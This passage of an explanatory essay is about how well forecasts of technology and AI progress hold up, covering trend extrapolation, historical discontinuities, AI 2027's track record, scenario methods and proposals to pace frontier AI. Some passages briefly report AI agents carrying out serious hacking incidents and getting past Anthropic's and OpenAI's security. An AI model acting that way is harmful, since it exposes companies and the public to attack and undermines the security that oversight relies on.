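Farmer and Lafond tested the method with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical error for solar panels to about 1.6-fold at five years and 3.2-fold at 20. Even so, they put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only 5%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon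 Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that the random walk also gave fairly realistic ranges for economic variables that don't return to a stable average.

These results make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, which they could tell only from the full record. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive. Nobody in 1960 had the data to say which would improve, and for decades afterward American experts underestimated nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

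Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. The cost of milk fell 2% a year with hardly any noise, while DNA sequencing improved faster than anything else in the data and was also the most erratic. The trends in AI are even steeper, but a steep trend doesn't guarantee that a forecast can give a precise date.

### How often technologies jump off the trend

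A random walk allows for many small surprises, but a single large jump is a different problem. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years, and called a jump robust if the new point clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

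| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another was the transatlantic telegraph of 1858, though only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

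These frequencies are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The number of jumps counted also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier ships better.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature, such as the height of a building. Of 16 such trends for products, 13 had at least one jump. Of six measures closer to what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, only two had a jump, and neither had one equal to 100 years of progress. A designer can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was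 too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. An AI benchmark can be a similarly narrow measure, so a jump in one score is weaker evidence of a jump in usefulness.

Some sudden jumps in technology were predictable. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace explains the jump in transatlantic speed in 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed the ocean about four times as fast as the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone who tracked both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Similarly, improvements in an AI agent's speed and cost may make no difference to a business until the agent is reliable enough to use, when the business would benefit from all of them at once.

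AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to ten years of progress in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when neural networks cut errors in 2012. These findings offer limited reassurance, because the image data covered only two earlier years and a ten-year threshold can miss large jumps when progress is fast. AI time horizons, for example, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, ten years of progress means growth of more than 100,000-fold, and an overnight eightfold gain would count as less than two years.

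### What happened to old forecasts

Price trends are the easiest case. Most technology forecasts concern whether and when something will exist, and reviews of them have produced very different results. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten US Army scientists grade 81 predictions about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including one novel, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. They contrast this with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, in which Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones.

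The gap comes largely from how the studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed anywhere by 2020, so a weapon that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. They also gave partial credit and ignored the forecasters' caveats. Fye's team required the date to be right to within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by at most three years. Forecasters in the 1990s could apparently tell which military technologies were feasible, which is easier than predicting when they would appear.

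Fye and colleagues likewise found that expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted dates best. Surveys of AI researchers fit this pattern, since respondents predicted the order of most of the mental tasks well but missed some dates by decades. The mistaken dates in Fye's sample were too early as often as too late, so a forecaster can't correct them by adding a few years.

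A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered forecasts of at least ten years, including many about population and the economy. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Longer forecasts did no worse than shorter ones, but that may only reflect the scoring rule, under which a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as correct.

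Accuracy also varies by subject. In the military forecasts, information technologies such as sensors and communications scored 0.87, and physical ones such as weapons and vehicles scored 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result for predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. These results are mildly encouraging for AI, but neither includes technologies that nobody predicted, and Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions.

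### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser (2019) examined the record of past long-range forecasts for a grant-making foundation, which had commissioned the Mullins study, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn very little from it. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then, but whether that counts depends on what the forecasters meant. Other forecasts are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could check the outcomes of only 435.

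Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a poor result if they were 90% sure of each and an excellent one if they were 50% sure. There is usually no simple method to compare their predictions with either, so a high score may mean only that the questions were easy, such as whether the world would have more people in 2000 than in 1980.

Muehlhauser also questions what a good score would prove. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Almost no study was an experiment that could separate a method's effect from its users' skill. Forecasts by people without training in probability may be poor evidence of what trained forecasters can do. The best studies avoid most of these faults, but when Muehlhauser wrote, they had hardly any results for forecasts more than five years ahead.

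AI forecasting has improved on earlier technology forecasting in some ways. Surveys collect probabilities, and several groups publish their past errors. But very few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, a weakness that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also identifies.

### Where AI differs from solar panels

Technological progress is harder to project when the way it is measured changes. A kilowatt-hour in 1960 is the same as one today, so its price forms a single series. Farmer and Lafond had trouble with televisions, whose quality rose as their price fell. The problem is much worse for AI, because leading benchmarks are often saturated within two years of release, and each change of test can distort the trend. A 20-year projection would span perhaps ten such changes.

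**Inputs can't keep growing at the same rate.** If Anthropic's spending on computation kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in four years, roughly a third of the US economy, so its growth must slow before then. Whether AI progress slows too depends on whether it is closer to Moore's law, in which technology improves with time, or Wright's law, in which it improves with cumulative production. If progress depends on inputs, as the scaling laws for language models suggest, it will slow unless AI's own research compensates. The historical data can't distinguish between these possibilities, since production of the technologies in the sample mostly kept growing.

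A long-range projection has to allow for new methods replacing old ones. A price record that spans several generations of a technology includes the effects of switching between them, so the noise term estimated from it covers some future switches. A three-year record may contain one switch or none. Testing more models within those three years doesn't help, because the estimated drift in a random walk depends only on the first and last points, and only a longer record improves it. A new method can also permanently change the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.4 degrees a year until a new family of superconductors was discovered in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

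Forecasts about AI can change how quickly it develops. A prediction that AI will soon do most office work can attract investment that makes this happen sooner, or alarm a government into imposing restrictions that delay it. Forecasts also influenced older technologies to some extent; chipmakers, for example, used Moore's law to plan their products. The effect is probably larger for AI, because investors commit hundreds of billions of dollars based on the capabilities they expect. It also makes forecasts hard to grade, because a warning may look mistaken if people act on it and prevent what it predicted.

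These four problems do little harm over a year or two, when the test, the methods and the growth of spending may all stay roughly the same. Over 20 years all four apply, so a forecaster should expect at least as much error as the random-walk formula gives.

### One curve through all of history

The most ambitious projections fit a single curve to the whole human past. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 128 milestones from sources including the astronomer Carl Sagan, ChatGPT and a Nobel laureate. He grouped them into 14 clusters, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023, and treated each cluster as one milestone. He assumed that all 14 are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional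 to the time until the next one.

Modis then fits a bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate of an S-curve, to these values. The curve appears to fit very well, with an R² of about 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. It peaks at about the present, which implies that milestones will now come further apart. The next would arrive in 2050 to 2052 and the one after in 2085 to 2092.

The high R² is poor evidence for those dates. The early milestones are thousands of years apart and all have values close to zero, so any curve that starts low will match them. Modis acknowledges that the six latest milestones largely determine the fit, and the curve has three adjustable numbers. An exponential fits the data up to the Renaissance just as well, but extending it would predict milestones arriving ever faster instead of ever more slowly.

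In 2022, Modis used the method to forecast the next milestone for about 2033, with AI as a candidate. He now dates that milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than he forecast and only a year after he made the forecast. Despite this error, the updated curve has nearly the same excellent fit.

Modis himself raises another objection. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and that alone could make milestones seem to crowd together towards the present. He replies that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten. This is reasonable for fire and the printing press, but less convincing for the last 30 years, because nobody yet knows which recent events will still seem important in 500 years.

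The fit supports the modest claim that, in these lists, the events people consider most important are closer together in recent centuries, though the gaps have lately not been shrinking as fast as before. It can't be used to predict what the next milestone will be, and the date it gives depends heavily on the assumption that milestones are equally important. If AI proves twice as important as the internet, the same curve and formula put the next milestone at about 2080 instead of 2052.

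## How can several possible paths be charted, and can the path be changed?

A forecaster who distrusts any single curve can describe several paths and then watch for signs of which one the world is on. The best-known stories about AI's future got the general direction right but misjudged dates and sometimes the order of events. Governments and companies can also try to change the path by funding protective technologies early or by slowing the leading developers together, though competition makes both difficult.

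### Building scenarios from uncertain drivers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, then kept nine that mattered to policy and were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped a global recession, for example, because it would affect AI mainly through other factors, by making larger models harder to fund.

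Each of the nine drivers is a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. Other questions are whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models.

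Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule removes the 128 combinations with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without that automation. Another removes the 64 with a clear front-runner, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no treaty. Since 16 combinations break both rules, 336 remain after applying the two.

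Both rules are debatable. A government could start a huge AI project because it expects automated research, before anyone has achieved it. The front-runner could also be Chinese, in which case the American lead would certainly be less than a year.

CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. The result has five storylines, each with alternative endings:

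- **Plateau:** large training runs bring disappointing returns.
- **Big AI:** progress is steady, and private companies dominate.
- **Diplomacy:** a major AI incident slows development.
- **Arms Race:** governments back rival projects.
- **Take-off:** automated research leads to superintelligence.

CFG gives no probabilities, and readers can't estimate them by counting its endings. It left out futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse because they seemed less useful to policymakers, not because they seemed unlikely.

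### Early indicators

Scenarios help with decisions only if people can tell early which one is unfolding. CFG gave two yearly measures for each scenario: the size of the largest training run and the best score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks.

The first measure separates the storylines slowly. Training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, so after one year they differ only by a factor of 1.4, a gap easily hidden by uncertainty about company spending. RE-Bench scores should be more informative. From 0.75 in 2024, they typically rise by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slow storylines and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. After two years, the slow storylines would be at 0.85 to 0.95 and the fast ones at 1.15 to 1.25.

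An indicator's value depends on how much more likely it is to appear on one path than on another. Suppose a planner considers Plateau and Take-off equally likely, and gives a RE-Bench score above 1.1 a 10% chance in Plateau and a 60% chance in Take-off. Seeing that score should shift the planner's odds to 6 to 1 in favour of Take-off. Even a dramatic sign should leave the odds unchanged if it has a 60% chance on both paths.

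### One story with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, instead tells one detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It draws on trends, wargames and comments from experts. In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Coding automation comes in early 2026, China responds in the middle of that year, and AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

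Forecasters who write a story like this have to decide what happens each month and how one event leads to the next. Outsiders can also check the story's claims. A set of ten scenarios is harder to prove wrong, because something close to one of them will probably happen. But a vivid story can make one path seem more likely than it is, and readers may prepare only for that path.

Agreement between the two projects is weak evidence that either is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper bound.

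### How two stories have fared

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as close to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to master Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a surge of AI-generated propaganda, which had not come by 2025.

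The first two mistakes were about speed. Events came in the predicted order but about two to three times as fast. On propaganda, he correctly predicted that AI would learn to write persuasive text, but he overestimated how much people would use it. Alexander, who wrote this favourable review, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nobody seems to have scored the 2021 story claim by claim.

*AI 2027* has been examined more closely, though also by its own team. The method is to write a detailed path, later estimate how fast events are following it, and stretch or shrink the remaining timeline to match. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the story's pace. The team averaged by category to get this figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally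 gave 75%.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slower than predicted. The story's Automated Coder arrives around the end of 2026, about 20 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 27 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months and arrive in early 2028.

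Even at 75% of the story's pace, AI progress would be much faster than Lifland, one of the story's writers, had expected. His own median for a similar coding milestone was 2030.

### Errors of speed and errors of order

If everything ran at 75% of the predicted pace, every date would move but the order would stay the same. The individual predictions show that events did not all slow down together:

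| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Top American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its main AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Leading company can keep out major criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Still vulnerable to AI agents in August 2026 |
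| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2026, at Anthropic |

The last row comes from November, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's investigation of Anthropic to calculate that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the story. In February the same team had thought AI's contribution to research was well behind schedule. Much of that difference reflects better information about one company, so a single score for the story can shift a lot without any sudden change in the world.

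Together, the last two rows suggest that the story has events in the wrong order. In the story, AI can do three-week tasks reliably before it makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three working weeks are 120 hours, which is about 39 times the horizon METR measured in May and 13 times the nearly nine hours projected for the autumn. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on real research work are even shorter and fall further behind the story each month. If both his figures and METR's are roughly right, AI sped up research by helping people with many short tasks, well before it could carry out long projects alone.

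The security prediction matters more for safety. In the story, the leading company is well protected against criminals before AI greatly accelerates research. In reality, the acceleration seems to have come first, while agents could still get past the defences of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Multiplying every date by the same factor would not reveal this problem, because the events would stay in the same order.

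### Routes beyond human level

Most scenarios become vague once AI matches people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, tried to map what comes next. They characterise artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and describe four routes to it:

- Developers scale up human-level AI with more computing power.
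- Researchers discover a new kind of AI.
- Large numbers of AI systems work together and achieve what none could alone.
- AI improves AI, and the improvements feed on themselves.

The routes can combine, but they would have different warning signs. The first would show up in computing budgets, and the third in experiments that add more agents to a project. A new kind of AI might arrive with hardly any warning, as the transformer did.

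The report estimates growth in effective compute by multiplying the yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold). The result is about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Even if spending stopped growing, cheaper computation and better algorithms would still cut the cost of an AI task by about three-quarters each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization": the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. This could change society a great deal even if the best models stopped improving.

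The effect of all this computation on capability is much less certain. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute brings one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows tenfold a year. Progress on either path could slow if developers run out of good data, stronger models cost much more to run, or research takes up chips that would otherwise serve users. The report gives no firm date for superintelligence, but it suggests preparing for a series of upheavals rather than one large step when AI reaches human level.

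### What the forecasting methods lack

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, examined surveys, prediction markets, compute models and trend projections. It found that none of these methods has a track record of forecasting AGI, and none can have one until AGI arrives. Success on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

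The review also found too little independent checking. Most of the influential models are the work of a single team or even one person, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce the results. Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians did not learn this until OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking.

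RAND's team rated trends in computing power, investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as the strongest signals, and specific dates as among the weakest. The team argued that the shift is more convincing because it appears across independent methods, but warned that these methods are less independent than they look because forecasters share social networks and incentives. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the team had to correct errors, including references to nonexistent papers.

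Planners should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. For example, once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or automates more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider plans that assume slow progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers a safety plan poor if it would not be ready for crucial events in 2027 or would fail if they came later.

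### Asking what would follow

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. It can show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would happen afterwards. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI matched top human researchers.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. Any such two-year period would have to begin by January 2027.

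| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

With the condition, the gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. This suggests that they had doubted AI would manage such projects. If they gave AI a 30% chance of doing so, their overall forecast of 8% would imply about a 3.7% chance of acceleration if AI failed. This is only an illustration, since group medians need not follow the arithmetic that a single person's forecasts should.

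Day-long tasks were less informative because many participants already expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench by 2027. The experts in the pilot thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups also disagreed about the consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects. The numbers are only suggestive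 because there were just 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Conditional forecasts need particular care when the condition is a policy. If governments would pause AI only after a disaster, forecasts that assume a pause will contain many disasters, even if pausing makes the world safer. To estimate the effect of a pause, forecasters have to compare scenarios that are alike until the decision whether to pause.

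### Hastening protective technologies

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less risky. For AI, examples might be better ways to monitor agents, automatic software repair, and narrow tools that do a job without a general-purpose agent.

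Suppose a new kind of automated attack is 24 months away and the defence against it is 30 months away. If extra money makes work on the defence 1.5 times as fast, the defence arrives after 20 months, four months before the attack, without anyone having to stop the attack's development.

The strategy has worked in energy. Governments subsidised solar panels while they were expensive. If production lowers costs, as in Wright's law, the subsidies made panels cheap sooner by increasing production. If costs fell only with time, as in Moore's law, the subsidies would have changed only who bought panels early.

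In AI, the same capability can often protect or do harm. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and also drafted repairs. Funding work on either finding or repairing flaws would probably advance both. A developer can give defenders access first, but this helps only if they install the repairs before attackers get similar tools.

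### How competition limits the choice

Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) examines why societies seem unable to refuse powerful technologies. He argues that they can refuse, but that those that do put themselves at a military and economic disadvantage. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Once American warships arrived in 1853, military weakness became much more dangerous. Societies therefore have more freedom to refuse a technology when their rivals are weak or far behind, or accept the same limits.

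AI companies have little room to pause by this standard. A company that is two months ahead and pauses for six will be four months behind if its rivals continue at the same pace. *AI 2027* described a leader three to nine months ahead, but the real lead among American companies was at most two months. If those companies paused together, they would still have to consider China, whose best models were about four months behind in August on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues suspect the true gap was larger.

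### Proposals to slow the frontier

Leading companies have shown some willingness to accept shared limits. After AI agents caused several serious hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. In November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He also saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones describes this view as an outlier even among people worried about AI.

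In August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The team can use its forecasting model to estimate how much cutting the computing power for AI development would delay later milestones.

A general slowdown would leave the order in which AI capabilities arrive mostly unchanged, but it would lengthen the gaps between them. Hospitals, for example, would have more time to install a defence against an attack before that attack arrives.

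Any agreement to limit AI needs a way to measure how far a model has advanced. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Companies could exceed these limits only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

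Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and has improved predictably with scale. But under the scaling formula fitted to Chinchilla's data, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters takes 100 times the computation and lowers perplexity only from about 8.4 to 7.1, so a limit on perplexity would have to be very precise to restrain anyone.

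Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover those scaling laws, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. METR had a similar reason for not basing its 2025 pilot on perplexity, which doesn't capture reasoning and other gains from post-training. METR instead defined progress by a hypothetical expert panel's judgement of each model's economic value. This measure is broader but far harder to write into an agreement.

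Kaplan's last objection means that a badly chosen limit could accidentally change the order in which capabilities arrive. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. If companies could no longer improve their models' prediction of text, they might put more effort into mathematics, code and hacking, and models could get further ahead in those areas while their judgement improved slowly. To avoid this, an agreement would need to require direct tests of dangerous capabilities as well as a limit on a general score.
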